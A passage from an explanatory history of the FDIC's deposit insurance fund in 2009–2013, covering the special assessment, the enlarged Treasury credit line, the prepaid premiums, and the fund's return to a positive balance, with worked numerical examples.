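The forecast then proved too low. By the same arithmetic, a balance of minus $20.9 billion means the FDIC had booked about $80 billion of losses by the end of 2009, more than it had predicted in May for the full five years. The contingent loss reserve grew from $24 billion to $44 billion over the year, even though failures used up much of what had been in it.

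A larger charge would have helped, but the amount needed was much more than anything the FDIC proposed in May. The following estimates assume the same losses in every case and that each additional charge would have raised money at the same rate as the first.

| Special assessments in 2009 | Revenue ($ billion) | Fund balance at year-end ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −26.4 |
| The actual charge | 5.5 | −20.9 |
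| All three charges allowed by the final rule | 16.5 | −9.9 |
| The original 20 basis points | 15.0 | −11.4 |
| The original 20 basis points plus two further charges of 10 | 30.0 | +3.6 |

The original charge might have delayed the fund's fall below zero but would not have prevented it. Only the maximum under the February rule, 40 basis points in seven months, would have kept the balance positive at the end of the year. Even that result is optimistic, because a $30 billion levy would probably have caused some additional banks to fail.

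The special assessment was therefore too small for its stated purpose. Ending the year with the fund at zero would have taken $26.4 billion, almost five times the $5.5 billion charged, and insured banks had little income to pay it with. As a group they lost $3.7 billion in the second quarter of 2009, when they booked the charge. Without it, they would have made a small profit before tax.

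## May 2009: A larger right to borrow from the Treasury

On May 20, 2009, two days before the FDIC settled on the smaller special assessment, section 204 of the Helping Families Save Their Homes Act raised the FDIC's Treasury borrowing limit from $30 billion to $100 billion. Until the end of 2010, the limit could go as high as $500 billion. The FDIC never drew on the credit line, so its value is hard to judge.

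### The bargain over the special assessment

The old limit of $30 billion dated from December 1991. In her April 2009 speech, Bair told bankers that the industry had tripled in size since then, so a limit of $90 billion would only have kept pace. According to Getter and Gonzales, the FDIC asked Congress to raise the limit to $100 billion on February 3, more than three weeks before the FDIC voted for the special assessment. A House bill included that limit. Christopher Dodd, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, introduced a Senate bill that added the temporary increase to $500 billion.

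Bair used the special assessment to argue for the Senate bill. On March 5, six days after the board's vote, she wrote to Dodd that the $30 billion line left only a "thin margin of error" for losses from bank failures, and that this was why the FDIC had to charge banks so much. She offered to reduce the assessment if Congress enlarged the line. American Banker's *FDIC to Slash Special Fee* (2009) reported that the assessment would fall from 20 basis points to around 10. This gave banks a reason to support the bill, and their trade groups welcomed the offer. Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Timothy Geithner, the Treasury Secretary, also pressed for a larger line, according to NBC Philadelphia's *FDIC Wants Bail out Too*.

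### Who had to agree

The Act set stricter conditions for borrowing above $100 billion.

| | Up to $100 billion | From $100 billion to $500 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Available | Permanently | May 20, 2009, to December 31, 2010 |
| Who had to agree | The FDIC's board and the Treasury Secretary | Two-thirds of the FDIC's board, two-thirds of the Federal Reserve Board, and the Treasury Secretary in consultation with the President |
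| What Congress received | A copy of the repayment agreement within 30 days of the loan | The same, plus a prompt report on why the FDIC needed the higher limit and how it would use the money |
| Permitted use | Deposit insurance | Deposit insurance, but not the Treasury's programs to buy or guarantee troubled assets |

Neither amount required another vote in Congress, which had provided a standing appropriation for these loans since 1989. The borrowing provision in the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking* directs the Treasury Secretary to lend what the FDIC's board considers necessary, but it also makes each loan subject to the Secretary's approval.

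The borrowing limits already had one exception. According to the GAO, the October 2008 law that raised deposit insurance coverage to $250,000 also let the FDIC borrow whatever it needed to pay for the added coverage. The exception was to last as long as the higher coverage, which the 2009 Act extended from the end of 2009 to the end of 2013.

### Eight years to restore the fund

Section 204 also lengthened the normal period for a restoration plan from five years to eight. The FDIC could still take longer in extraordinary circumstances, but it no longer needed that exception to justify a seven-year plan.

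The extra time helps banks less than it first appears to. The invented fund from the first section had $70 million after one failure and needed another $22 million to reach a reserve ratio of 1.15 percent. If deposits do not grow, its members can close the gap at a rate of 4 basis points a year over five years, or 2.5 over eight. That is a reduction of almost two-fifths. If insured deposits and the assessment base both grow by 5 percent a year, the required rate is about 7.4 basis points over five years and 6 over eight, a reduction of only a fifth. The fund has more time to reach its target, but the target keeps rising. (These figures leave aside interest, running costs and further failures.)

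### How a loan would have worked

Before lending, the Treasury had to sign an agreement with the FDIC that set a repayment schedule and showed that income from assessments would cover the principal and interest within that schedule. The two agencies also had to consult the banking committees of both houses of Congress about the terms, including any emergency special assessment. The Treasury Secretary set a minimum interest rate with reference to current yields on Treasury securities of similar maturity.

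Suppose the invented fund has just paid the failed bank's depositors. It has $20 million in liquid assets and a claim on the failed bank, from which the FDIC expects to recover $50 million. The FDIC wants another $20 million in cash, which it can borrow or collect from the members.

| $ million | Before | After borrowing 20 | After charging members 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid assets | 20 | 40 | 40 |
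| Claim on the failed bank, at expected value | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Debt to the Treasury | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| **Fund balance** | 70 | 70 | 90 |
| **Reserve ratio** | 0.875% | 0.875% | 1.125% |

The FDIC records the loan by adding $20 million in cash to its assets and $20 million in debt to its liabilities, so the balance does not change. An assessment raises the balance because it brings in the same cash without the debt.

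A loan gives the members more time to pay. If the fund borrows $20 million at 2 percent and repays the principal in five equal annual instalments, the members owe $4.4 million in the first year and $21.2 million in total, including $1.2 million in interest. The first payment is 4 basis points of their combined $11 billion assessment base, compared with 18 if they paid the whole $20 million at once. The fund's balance rises only as the members pay their assessments, because each repayment of principal reduces its cash and its debt by the same amount.

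The FDIC could also borrow from the Federal Financing Bank, a lender within the Treasury that buys debt issued or guaranteed by federal agencies to reduce their borrowing costs. At the end of 2008, the FDIC had an agreement to borrow up to $100 billion from it. The Financing Bank sets its own terms, and the law requires a repayment agreement only for the Treasury credit line, not for Financing Bank loans.

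Some comment letters on the special assessment had suggested that the FDIC borrow from the banks themselves. The law also allowed this, but such loans counted against the FDIC's limit on borrowing from the Treasury. Banks could lend only out of their capital or retained earnings, at an interest rate no higher than roughly the yield on Treasury securities.

### The cap on the fund's obligations

A separate formula, the maximum obligation limitation, restricts how much of this borrowing the FDIC can actually do. Under the U.S. Code, the fund's obligations may not exceed the sum of three amounts:

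- its cash or equivalent holdings
- 90 percent of the estimated market value of its other assets
- the amount the FDIC is authorized to borrow from the Treasury.

Loans and guarantees other than deposit insurance count as obligations. The FDIC values any contingent liability at its expected cost. Because deposit insurance is exempt, the cap does not reduce what depositors can claim, but it can limit how much the FDIC can borrow to pay them.

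Suppose the invented fund has a Treasury credit line of $60 million. Before it borrows, its obligations are capped at $125 million: $20 million for its liquid assets (treated here as cash), $45 million for the claim on the failed bank, and $60 million for the credit line. If it borrows $20 million, the additional cash raises the cap to $145 million, but the new debt counts as $20 million of obligations, so the fund can still take on $125 million more, the same as before.

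Bank failures use up this room to borrow. If a second, identical bank fails, the fund borrows another $40 million, spends its $80 million of cash on depositors and acquires another claim worth $50 million. The cap is now $150 million, made up of $90 million for the two claims and $60 million for the credit line. The fund owes $60 million, so it can borrow $90 million more. The failure reduced that room by $35 million, which is the $30 million expected loss plus a tenth of the $50 million that the FDIC expects to recover. The fund has now exhausted its Treasury line, so it would have to borrow the remaining $90 million elsewhere, for example from the Federal Financing Bank.

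At the end of 2008, the FDIC could in principle borrow $30 billion from the Treasury and $100 billion from the Financing Bank, but the GAO reported that the cap limited the total to $69.0 billion. The cap had fallen from $83.6 billion a year earlier because the fund's own assets had shrunk, even though the FDIC had become much more likely to need a loan.

The 2009 Act offset this decline several times over. The formula includes the Treasury limit, so raising that limit by $70 billion raised the cap by the same amount, to about $139 billion on the year-end figures. With the full temporary increase, the cap would have been about $539 billion. The Act therefore let the FDIC use much more of its agreement with the Financing Bank without changing the agreement.

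### The loans of 1991–1993

The FDIC had borrowed to deal with failed banks once before, during the bank and thrift crisis of the late 1980s and early 1990s. According to the FDIC's history, it signed an agreement with the Federal Financing Bank on January 8, 1991, and first borrowed on June 30. Its debt peaked at $15 billion on June 15, 1992, and it repaid the last of it on August 6, 1993. The Resolution Trust Corporation, which Congress had created to deal with insolvent thrifts, borrowed up to $63 billion from the same lender and finished repaying it in 1998.

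The FDIC's Treasury credit line was $5 billion when this borrowing began. Congress raised it to $30 billion in December 1991, almost six months after the first loan. In 2009, Congress enlarged the line before the FDIC had borrowed anything.

The episode shows that the FDIC could borrow a large sum and repay it quickly, but it is weaker evidence on whether banks could repay a loan that covered losses. The FDIC used the money as working capital, to pay for failures until it could sell the failed banks' assets. When the invented fund pays out $80 million and later sells the bank's loans for $50 million, it can use the proceeds to repay most of what it borrowed, and its members have to cover only the $30 million loss. A fund that borrows to cover the loss itself has no assets to sell against the debt, so its members must repay all of it.

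### What the undrawn line was worth

Bair and the FDIC regarded the credit line as a safety margin that let banks pay less in the middle of a crisis. A larger line could replace the part of the special assessment meant to cover unforeseen losses, so banks would not have to pay in money that might never be needed.

In May 2009, the FDIC forecast $70 billion of losses for the five years through 2013. By the end of 2009, it had already booked about $80 billion of losses on banks that failed that year or that it expected to fail. It did not use its Treasury credit line to cover them, because it collected future premiums early. The line mainly helped by making a smaller charge defensible in May, when nobody knew how the year would turn out.

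Bair also argued that the Senate bill would "leave no doubt" that the FDIC had the resources to protect depositors. It is difficult to tell whether the larger line calmed anyone. Depositors already had the government's promise, and insured deposits had grown by 11 percent in 2008, when the limit was still $30 billion. But the promise alone did not provide cash immediately after a bank failed, and without the larger line the FDIC might have had to wait for Congress to legislate before it could pay. Avoiding that delay is a more convincing benefit than reassuring the public.

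Critics saw the larger credit line as a bailout. ProPublica's *Next in Line for a Bailout, the FDIC?* (2009) raised the possibility in its headline. *Senate Bill to Loan $500 Billion to FDIC* (2009), a short comment from the free-market Foundation for Economic Education, responded to the bill with the words "Bleeding becomes hemorrhaging" and recommended an older essay on private deposit insurance. Neither piece explained how the credit line worked.

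The financial columnist Andrew Ross Sorkin made a more specific complaint in an April 2009 column, which the blogger Don the Libertarian Democrat (2009) reposted. Under the plan he criticized, the FDIC would guarantee loans to investors who bought troubled assets from banks. The investors would owe nothing if the assets lost value, so the risk would pass to the FDIC and ultimately to taxpayers, without a vote in Congress. The FDIC's existing guarantees were already far larger than the fund. According to the GAO, its maximum exposure under the programs for new bank debt and large non-interest-bearing accounts was $904 billion at the end of 2008, while the fund's balance was $17.3 billion.

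The 2009 Act addressed part of this complaint. It barred the FDIC from borrowing above $100 billion to support the Treasury's programs to buy or guarantee troubled assets. It also changed who could be charged when the FDIC lost money on emergency measures to protect the financial system. Previously, the FDIC could recover such losses only from insured banks. The Act let it also charge the companies that owned them, if the Treasury Secretary agreed.

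The critics' best argument is that the borrowing provision sets no fee for keeping the credit line open, whereas a company usually pays its bank for a similar commitment. At an illustrative fee of 0.25 percent a year, banks would have paid $250 million for the $100 billion line, or $1.25 billion if the limit had risen to $500 billion. The $250 million is only about 2 percent of the $12 billion in regular premiums that the FDIC expected to collect in 2009. But a private lender might have charged much more, because the FDIC would need the money during a banking crisis, when lending to it would be riskiest.

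Banks would have had to repay any loan with interest, as the FDIC did in 1993, and the Treasury could not lend at all unless assessments were expected to cover the debt. Formally, the credit line let banks postpone their payments and did not commit the Treasury to absorb losses they could not afford. But the Treasury would have had to rely on a forecast of what the surviving banks could pay, and the FDIC's forecasts in 2008 and 2009 were far too optimistic. If such a forecast had failed after the Treasury had lent $100 billion, taxpayers would have been exposed to the shortfall.

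Most of the public's exposure came from the government's promise to protect insured depositors, rather than from the credit line. That promise held whether or not the FDIC had a right to borrow, and banks paid no separate fee for it either. The reserve ratio measures the fund's net worth, not its cash. American Banker confused the two in March 2009 when it suggested that the Treasury might have to provide money if the ratio fell to zero. The ratio fell below zero in September, and the FDIC did not need a loan.

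The fund was therefore "industry-funded" in the sense that banks paid for the failures and it never borrowed from the Treasury to cover them, but the public carried some of the risk. Banks paid a smaller special assessment in 2009 partly because the fund could borrow from the Treasury if needed, and they paid nothing for that backing.

The FDIC has kept the same policy since. *Designated Reserve Ratio for 2026* (Felton 2025), a staff memo to the board, still describes the line as appropriate for unforeseen losses but not for expected ones. The permanent limit was still $100 billion at the end of 2024, when the cap on the fund's obligations was $232.0 billion, according to the FDIC's *Annual Report 2024*. The line fell from 2.1 percent of insured deposits at the end of 2008 to about 0.9 percent in June 2025, partly because the later figure includes deposits covered by the higher insurance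 limit.

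## September–December 2009: A negative balance and three years of premiums paid in advance

On September 28, 2009, two days before banks paid the special assessment, the FDIC's research staff told the board that the fund's balance would be negative at the end of the month despite the assessment. Murton (2009), in *Special Assessment, Restoration Plan and Proposal for Maintaining Fund Liquidity*, forecast that bank failures from 2009 through 2013 would cost about $100 billion, up from $70 billion in the May forecast. Failures earlier in 2009 accounted for about $25 billion of that cost, and Murton expected most of the $100 billion to be incurred in 2009 and 2010.

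The fund was also running out of cash. Murton projected that, from the first quarter of 2010, the FDIC would need more cash than it had, and that the gap could be large throughout 2010 and 2011. In September the FDIC stopped trying to keep the balance positive and focused on having enough cash to close banks.

### Where the cash had gone

The fund's total assets grew from about $55 billion in June 2008 to almost $65 billion in June 2009. Nearly all of them were cash and Treasury securities in June 2008, but only about $22 billion were a year later. Much of the rest consisted of claims on failed banks, which the FDIC could not spend until it had sold the banks' loans.

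The FDIC had already found one way to conserve cash. In 90 of the 140 failures of 2009, it sold nearly the whole bank, including the bad loans, and promised to share the buyer's future losses. It typically covered 80 percent of the losses on those loans up to a threshold and 95 percent beyond it, for five to ten years. The buyer took over the deposits along with the loans, so the FDIC needed little cash on the day of the failure. According to its *2009 Annual Report*, the FDIC expected to pay about $22.2 billion under these agreements and had paid only $0.9 billion by the end of the year. The agreements postponed the payments but not the accounting loss, because the FDIC included the expected payments in its estimate of each failure's cost.

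Official figures for the fund's liquid assets in June 2009 differ by almost $8 billion. Murton gave $22 billion, as did Bair in an August press release (FDIC, 2009), but the FDIC's history of the crisis gives "a little under $30 billion". *Second Quarter 2009 CFO Report to the Board* (App and Edwards, 2009) lists $22.0 billion in the fund's main portfolio and another $7.6 billion that the FDIC held separately, nearly all of it fees that banks had paid for the guarantees on their new debt. The history's figure includes both amounts, while Murton's includes only the first.

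| $ billion | June 30, 2009 | September 30, 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Main portfolio | 22.0 | 16.3 |
| Money held separately for guarantee programs | 7.6 | 7.1 |
| **Total** | 29.7 | 23.4 |

(Some totals in this table and the later ones differ slightly from the sum of their parts because of rounding.)

Murton's narrower figure is a better measure of the money the FDIC could count on for bank failures, because it might have needed the guarantee fees to cover losses on the guarantees. But by the autumn, the FDIC was keeping those fees in overnight investments so that it could also use them for bank failures if necessary, according to App and Edwards's *Third Quarter 2009 CFO Report to the Board* (2009).

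The main portfolio shrank by more than 25% in the third quarter, even though banks had just paid in $8.7 billion of regular premiums and the special assessment. When the FDIC issued its final rule on prepayment in November, it put liquid assets at about $23 billion on September 30, but this was slightly higher than Murton's figure for June only because it included the guarantee money. The FDIC spent $16.5 billion on failures during the third quarter, slightly more than the main portfolio still held at the end of it. Regular premiums brought in only about $3 billion a quarter, so Murton's warning about early 2010 was realistic.

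### The choices before the board

Murton compared several ways to raise money. They differed in how much cash they would bring in and whether they would raise the fund's balance or reduce banks' earnings.

| Option | Cash for the fund | Fund balance | Bank earnings | Interest | Federal debt limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One or two more special assessments | $5.5 billion or $11 billion | Rises at once | Fall at once | None | Does not count |
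| Higher regular rates | Rises each quarter | Rises each quarter | Fall each quarter | None | Does not count |
| Loan from the Treasury or the Federal Financing Bank | As much as the FDIC borrows | No change | Fall later, as premiums repay the loan | Yes | Counts, in the staff's view |
| Prepaid regular premiums | About $45 billion in December | No change at first, then rises each quarter | No change at first, then fall each quarter | None | Does not count, in the staff's view |

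Special assessments were the only quick way to raise the balance, and Murton's estimate for September 30 met the May rule's condition for another one. But two more would have brought in only $11 billion, and the FDIC would not have received the second payment until the end of March 2010. Raising $45 billion would have taken about eight assessments the size of the one banks had just paid. Banks as a group had earned $5.5 billion in the first quarter and lost $3.7 billion in the second.

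Higher regular rates had a similar drawback. The FDIC would have had to set them very high to close the gap in time, and banks would have had to book the cost while still absorbing losses on loans. Banks had set aside more than $300 billion for such losses over the previous five quarters.

A loan could have supplied enough cash, on repayment terms agreed with the Treasury. Murton objected that banks would eventually have to pay the interest, that the loan would count toward the legal limit on federal debt, and that the deposit insurance system would no longer be "directly industry-funded". The last objection was partly about appearances, since banks would have repaid the loan too. In a press release on September 29, the FDIC (2009) quoted Bair's promise that the industry would not "simply tap the shoulder of the increasingly weary taxpayer".

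The board seems to have ruled out borrowing before it met. On the eve of the vote, officials told The Washington Times (2009) that the FDIC was not considering loans from the Treasury or healthy banks, at least for the time being. They expected the FDIC to collect about $36 billion in advance, or $12 billion for each year from 2010 through 2012. The proposal was larger because it covered one more quarter, assumed that deposits would grow and added a rate increase.

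### Eight years to restore the ratio

On September 29 the board adopted Murton's recommendations. It proposed the prepayment, decided against further special assessments and extended the restoration plan from seven years to eight, as the May law allowed. The new deadline was the end of 2016. Rates would stay the same through 2010 and rise by 3 basis points for every bank on January 1, 2011.

The increase was worth roughly $2.3 billion a year, assuming an assessment base of about $7.5 trillion, the size implied by the fund's 2009 premiums. The board approved it 15 months in advance so that banks could plan for it. Murton expected bank earnings to recover enough by 2011 to absorb the cost.

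| Murton's projections | Rates unchanged | 3 basis points more from 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Fund balance positive again | Possibly not until 2013 | 2012 |
| Reserve ratio back at 1.15% | Late 2018 | First quarter of 2017 |

Even with the increase, the staff forecast that the fund would miss the new deadline by one quarter. Murton pointed out that projections so far ahead were very uncertain and that the board could raise rates later if necessary. Both points were reasonable, but the FDIC had still adopted a plan that, on its best estimate, would not quite do what the law required. It was also the agency's third timetable in less than a year. Each time, forecast losses had risen and the FDIC had given banks longer to pay.

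### How the FDIC calculated each bank's prepayment

The board approved the final rule on November 12. It appeared five days later in the Federal Register as *Prepaid Assessments* (2009) and took effect immediately, because the FDIC waived the usual 30-day delay. On December 30, each bank would pay its regular premium for the third quarter and its estimated premiums for the next 13 quarters, from the last quarter of 2009 through the end of 2012.

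The FDIC estimated those premiums in three steps:

1. It took the bank's assessment rate on September 30, 2009, and added 3 basis points a year for 2011 and 2012.
2. It took the bank's assessment base for the third quarter of 2009 and assumed that the base would grow by 5 percent a year.
3. It multiplied a quarter of the annual rate by the projected base for each of the 13 quarters and added up the results.

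Consider a bank with an assessment base of $1 billion and a rate of 14 basis points.

| Period | Quarters | Annual rate (basis points) | Average projected base ($ million) | Prepayment ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2009 | 1 | 14 | 1,012 | 0.35 |
| 2010 | 4 | 14 | 1,044 | 1.46 |
| 2011 | 4 | 17 | 1,096 | 1.86 |
| 2012 | 4 | 17 | 1,151 | 1.96 |
| **Total** | **13** | | | **5.63** |

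The rule increased the base "quarterly at a 5 percent annual growth rate", which is slightly ambiguous. The table uses quarterly growth that compounds to exactly 5 percent over a year. If the base instead grows by 1.25 percent each quarter, the total is $5.64 million. With no growth and no rate increase, the bank would have prepaid $4.55 million.

Many banks objected that the assumed 5 percent growth rate was too high, especially for banks that had been growing slowly. The FDIC replied that the industry's domestic deposits had grown faster than that over the previous one, three and five years, and that using a single rate was simple and fair. The assumption affected only how much a bank paid in advance. The FDIC still calculated the premium each quarter from the bank's actual base and rate, and deducted it from the prepayment.

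If the example bank's deposits grow faster than expected or its rating worsens, it uses up its prepayment early and goes back to paying each quarter in cash. If its base stays at $1 billion, its premiums for the 13 quarters come to $5.15 million, which leaves about $485,000 of the prepayment. Its premium for the first quarter of 2013, due on June 30 of that year, uses $425,000 of that, and the FDIC refunds the remaining $60,000.

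The FDIC had proposed to keep unused money until December 30, 2014, and every commenter who addressed the date thought it was too late. In response, the final rule moved the refund date 18 months earlier and let the FDIC refund the money even sooner if it had enough cash, though the agency thought this unlikely.

A bank could use its prepayment only for regular premiums, so a future special assessment would have required new money. A bank that needed cash could sell any part of its prepayment to another insured bank. In a merger, the unused amount went to the surviving bank. If a bank failed, the FDIC deducted any premiums it still owed and returned the rest to the bank's receiver, which handles its remaining assets and debts.

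### Which banks did not have to prepay

The FDIC could exempt a bank if prepaying would threaten its safety and soundness, and it had to notify these banks by November 23. Other banks could apply by December 1 if the payment would seriously drain their cash or cause "extraordinary hardship". The proposal had said "significant hardship", but the FDIC changed the wording to make clear that it would grant few requests. It also dropped partial exemptions because it thought the amounts would be too hard to calculate.

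An exempt bank kept paying its premiums every quarter, but it could ask the FDIC to withdraw the exemption and let it prepay. A bank might have wanted to do this because an exemption could suggest it was in trouble, though the rule contains no explanation.

According to the year-end accounts, banks that had prepaid owed $3.0 billion for the last quarter of 2009, and banks that had not prepaid owed about $281 million, or between 8 and 9 percent of the total. The FDIC therefore collected the cash from banks that owed more than 90 percent of premiums, while exempting banks that the payment might have pushed toward failure. A fund can raise emergency money from its members this way only if most of them are still healthy.

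### Two sets of books

Banks paid the fund $45.7 billion in cash on December 30. The payment did not raise the fund's balance or reduce the banks' capital.

When the example bank pays its $5.63 million, it exchanges cash for a prepaid expense, an asset that represents its right to more than three years of deposit insurance. It records the cost only as it uses up that right. The fund receives $5.63 million in cash but also records an equal liability, called unearned revenue, because it has not yet provided the insurance. Each quarter, the fund moves one quarter's premium from that liability into revenue, which raises its balance.

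The following table shows how each item has changed since just before the payment if the bank's actual premiums match the estimate. It leaves out taxes and anything the fund does with the money.

| $ million | December 30, 2009 | End of 2009 | End of 2010 | End of 2011 | End of 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bank:** cash | −5.63 | −5.63 | −5.63 | −5.63 | −5.63 |
| Bank: prepaid expense (asset) | +5.63 | +5.28 | +3.82 | +1.96 | 0 |
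| Bank: capital | 0 | −0.35 | −1.81 | −3.67 | −5.63 |
| **Fund:** cash | +5.63 | +5.63 | +5.63 | +5.63 | +5.63 |
| Fund: unearned revenue (liability) | +5.63 | +5.28 | +3.82 | +1.96 | 0 |
| Fund: balance | 0 | +0.35 | +1.81 | +3.67 | +5.63 |

A special assessment of $5.63 million would have immediately produced the figures in the last column, reducing the bank's capital and raising the fund's balance by the full amount.

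The prepayment did not lower banks' regulatory capital ratios either. Regulators compare a bank's capital with its assets, and they give riskier assets more weight. Claims on US government agencies can have a weight of zero, and the FDIC concluded that the prepaid expense qualified. A bank that used spare cash to prepay therefore had the same capital as before and no additional risk-weighted assets.

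### Below zero

The fund's balance fell from $10.4 billion in June to minus $8.2 billion in September and minus $20.9 billion in December. At the end of the year, the reserve ratio was minus 0.39 percent.

| $ billion | June 30 | September 30 | December 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted cash and Treasury securities | 21.7 | 16.1 | 59.6 |
| Claims on failed banks, at expected value | 21.7 | 30.3 | 38.4 |
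| Other assets | 21.4 | 16.1 | 12.6 |
| **Total assets** | 64.8 | 62.6 | 110.6 |
| Unearned revenue from prepayments | 0 | 0 | 42.7 |
| Contingent loss reserve | 32.0 | 38.9 | 44.0 |
| Money owed to the estates of failed banks | 11.1 | 20.1 | 34.7 |
| Other liabilities | 11.4 | 11.8 | 10.0 |
| **Total liabilities** | 54.4 | 70.8 | 131.4 |
| **Fund balance** | 10.4 | −8.2 | −20.9 |

In the third quarter, the FDIC booked $21.7 billion in insurance losses and earned only $3.0 billion in premiums. Fifty banks failed, and the agency expected to lose $14.3 billion on them. It also added to its reserve for later failures. Losses in the fourth quarter were $17.8 billion. The balance would have fallen further that quarter without nearly $2 billion in securities from Citigroup, which the FDIC counted as revenue when the bank ended a government guarantee of its assets early.

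The fund's liquid assets almost quadrupled in the fourth quarter, while its balance fell by $12.6 billion. Of the $45.7 billion that banks prepaid, $42.7 billion was still a liability on December 31. The other $3.0 billion was the fourth-quarter premium, which the fund had already earned and would have counted as revenue even if banks had not prepaid. Without the prepayment, the fund would have ended the year with about $14 billion in unrestricted cash and Treasury securities, less than it had spent on failures in the third quarter.

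The balance was negative because the FDIC had set aside $44.0 billion for expected losses at banks that were still open. Without that deduction, the balance would have been about $23 billion at the end of the year. The forecast was not obviously too pessimistic, since the agency thought further losses of up to about $24 billion were reasonably possible and, as usual, did not include them in the balance.

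The FDIC had imposed the special assessment because it feared that a negative balance would confuse the public, but in September it accepted that the balance would stay negative for years. This was in line with Dugan's argument in May, though the FDIC did not say so.

The FDIC tried to prevent confusion by explaining the difference between the fund's cash and its balance. When the agency announced the proposal, Bair said that insured deposits would be "100 percent safe, no matter what". At least some of the press got the distinction right this time. The Journal of Accountancy's *FDIC Insurance Fund Falls to Negative Balance* (2009) explained that the prepayment would greatly increase the fund's cash without initially changing its balance.

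### Why banks supported it

The FDIC received just over 800 comments on the prepayment, and the vast majority were in favor. The special assessment had drawn more than 14,000 comments. The American Bankers Association wrote that the prepayment plan would "strike the right balance", and the Independent Community Bankers of America also supported it. Commenters liked that the payment would not reduce their earnings and that the fund would owe no interest. Many called it the least costly and most palatable of the options.

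Banks supported prepayment compared with other ways of paying, and an overwhelming majority opposed another special assessment. Slightly fewer than half of the commenters endorsed the length of the prepayment period, and many wanted to prepay for only one or two years at a time. Several hundred letters, mostly form letters, asked the FDIC to calculate the prepayment from assets minus Tier 1 capital, as it had done for the special assessment, so that large banks would pay more. The FDIC refused because the prepayment was an advance on regular premiums, which were still based on deposits.

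A minority preferred a Treasury loan. They argued that the credit line existed for this kind of emergency, and that a loan would do little further damage to banks' reputation because the public already saw them as bailed out. One suggestion was to make prepayment voluntary and borrow the rest from the Treasury, charging the interest only to banks that had not prepaid. Opponents feared that the Treasury would demand special assessments as a condition of the loan, or restrict all banks as it had restricted those that took government capital.

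### A forced loan without interest?

Some commenters objected that the prepayment was really an interest-free loan from the industry. In economic terms they were right, because banks had to pay long before they owed the money, and the FDIC would return whatever it did not use and paid no interest in the meantime.

The FDIC paid no interest partly for legal reasons. It wrote that interest or a discount would mean it was "in substance borrowing from the industry", and the law allowed it to borrow from banks only if they lent voluntarily. A voluntary scheme might not have raised enough, and might have prevented banks from treating the payment as a prepaid expense. Paying no interest therefore helped the FDIC make the plan compulsory, which supports the critics' description of it as a forced loan.

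The FDIC's economic argument was stronger. It argued that banks would have to fund any interest through their own premiums, in the same proportions as they received it. This is true except for the exempt banks, which kept their cash and would have had to help pay the interest without receiving any. Some commenters wanted these banks to pay a higher premium in return for the exemption, but the FDIC did not adopt the idea.

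The loan's cost to banks depends mainly on what else they could have done with the money. The example bank would normally have paid its 13 premiums between March 2010 and March 2013, so it paid them an average of about 1.9 years early. The following estimates use simple interest and assume the whole industry paid equally early.

| Annual return the bank gives up | Cost to the example bank | Cost to all banks that prepaid |
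|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | $26,000 | $0.2 billion |
| 1% | $105,000 | $0.9 billion |
| 5% | $525,000 | $4.3 billion |

The first row describes a bank that would otherwise have left the money at the Federal Reserve, which was then paying 0.25 percent on reserves. Many banks were in roughly this position. Insured banks held more than $1.3 trillion in liquid balances in June 2009, 22 percent more than a year earlier, and the prepayment came to about 3.5 percent of those balances. The FDIC estimated that banks would lose only 0.03 to 0.04 percent of their total interest over the period.

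The last row describes a bank that had to make fewer loans or borrow at a high rate to replace the cash. Some commenters expected this, while others said that banks were holding extra cash because they expected deposits to fall and demand for loans to rise once the economy recovered. The burden appears to have been uneven. According to the FDIC, the prepayment was less than a quarter of cash and similar assets for 95.8 percent of the 4,597 smallest banks. It was a quarter or more for the remaining banks, nearly 200 in all, although some of them may have been exempt. The same plan would have been much more expensive for every bank if interest rates had been higher.

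The prepayment let banks pay $45.7 billion without reporting an immediate loss, which was a large part of its appeal and opens it to the related criticism that it was an accounting device. But the asset banks recorded was real. It replaced bills they would otherwise have had to pay, they could sell it to another bank, and they would get back any part they did not use. They also recorded the cost of each premium in the same quarter as they would have without prepaying. The fund reported its losses in full and showed a deficit of $20.9 billion. If the FDIC had counted the prepayment as revenue at once, the fund would have shown a misleading year-end balance of about $22 billion.

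The more serious limitation is that the FDIC could collect these premiums only once. Prepayment gave the fund money in 2009 that would otherwise have arrived in instalments through early 2013, and the only extra cost to banks was the interest they gave up. Regular premiums would therefore bring in little new cash for the next three years. If failures had used up the prepayment too, the FDIC would have had to impose special assessments, collect premiums for even later years or borrow. Commenters who supported a Treasury loan wanted the FDIC to borrow in that case, rather than ask banks for money a third time.

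## 2010–2013: How the fund returned to a positive balance and who paid

The fund's balance rose in every quarter from the start of 2010 and was positive by the end of June 2011, after seven quarters below zero. In September 2009, Murton had not expected a positive balance until 2012, even with a rate increase planned for 2011. The FDIC cancelled that increase in October 2010 and did not have to ask banks for emergency money a third time. Bank failures peaked at 157 in 2010, the most since 1992, and fell to 24 in 2013.

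### Where the money came from

The table below combines the accounts in the FDIC's 2011 and 2013 annual reports with the Congressional Research Service's figures for bank failures and the reserve ratio.

| $ billion | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | Four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance at start | −20.9 | −7.4 | 11.8 | 33.0 | −20.9 |
| Regular premiums | 13.6 | 13.5 | 12.4 | 9.7 | 49.2 |
| Downward revisions of losses | 0.8 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 5.7 | 15.1 |
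| Fees for guaranteeing bank debt | 0 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 0 | 8.5 |
| Other income | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Running costs | −1.6 | −1.6 | −1.8 | −1.6 | −6.6 |
| **Balance at end** | −7.4 | 11.8 | 33.0 | 47.2 | 47.2 |
| Reserve ratio at end | −0.12% | 0.17% | 0.44% | 0.79% | |
| Bank failures | 157 | 92 | 51 | 24 | 324 |

Premiums made up about two-thirds of everything that raised the balance, downward revisions of losses a fifth, and the guarantee fees about a ninth. In the FDIC's *Message from the Acting Chairman*, Martin Gruenberg attributed the growth in 2011 to premiums and fewer bank failures, which broadly matches the accounts.

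Revisions could add to the balance in 2010, despite 157 bank failures, because the FDIC had already reserved for most of them in 2009. In 2010 the agency booked $25.5 billion of losses on closed banks but also reduced the contingent loss reserve by $26.3 billion, which together raised the balance slightly.

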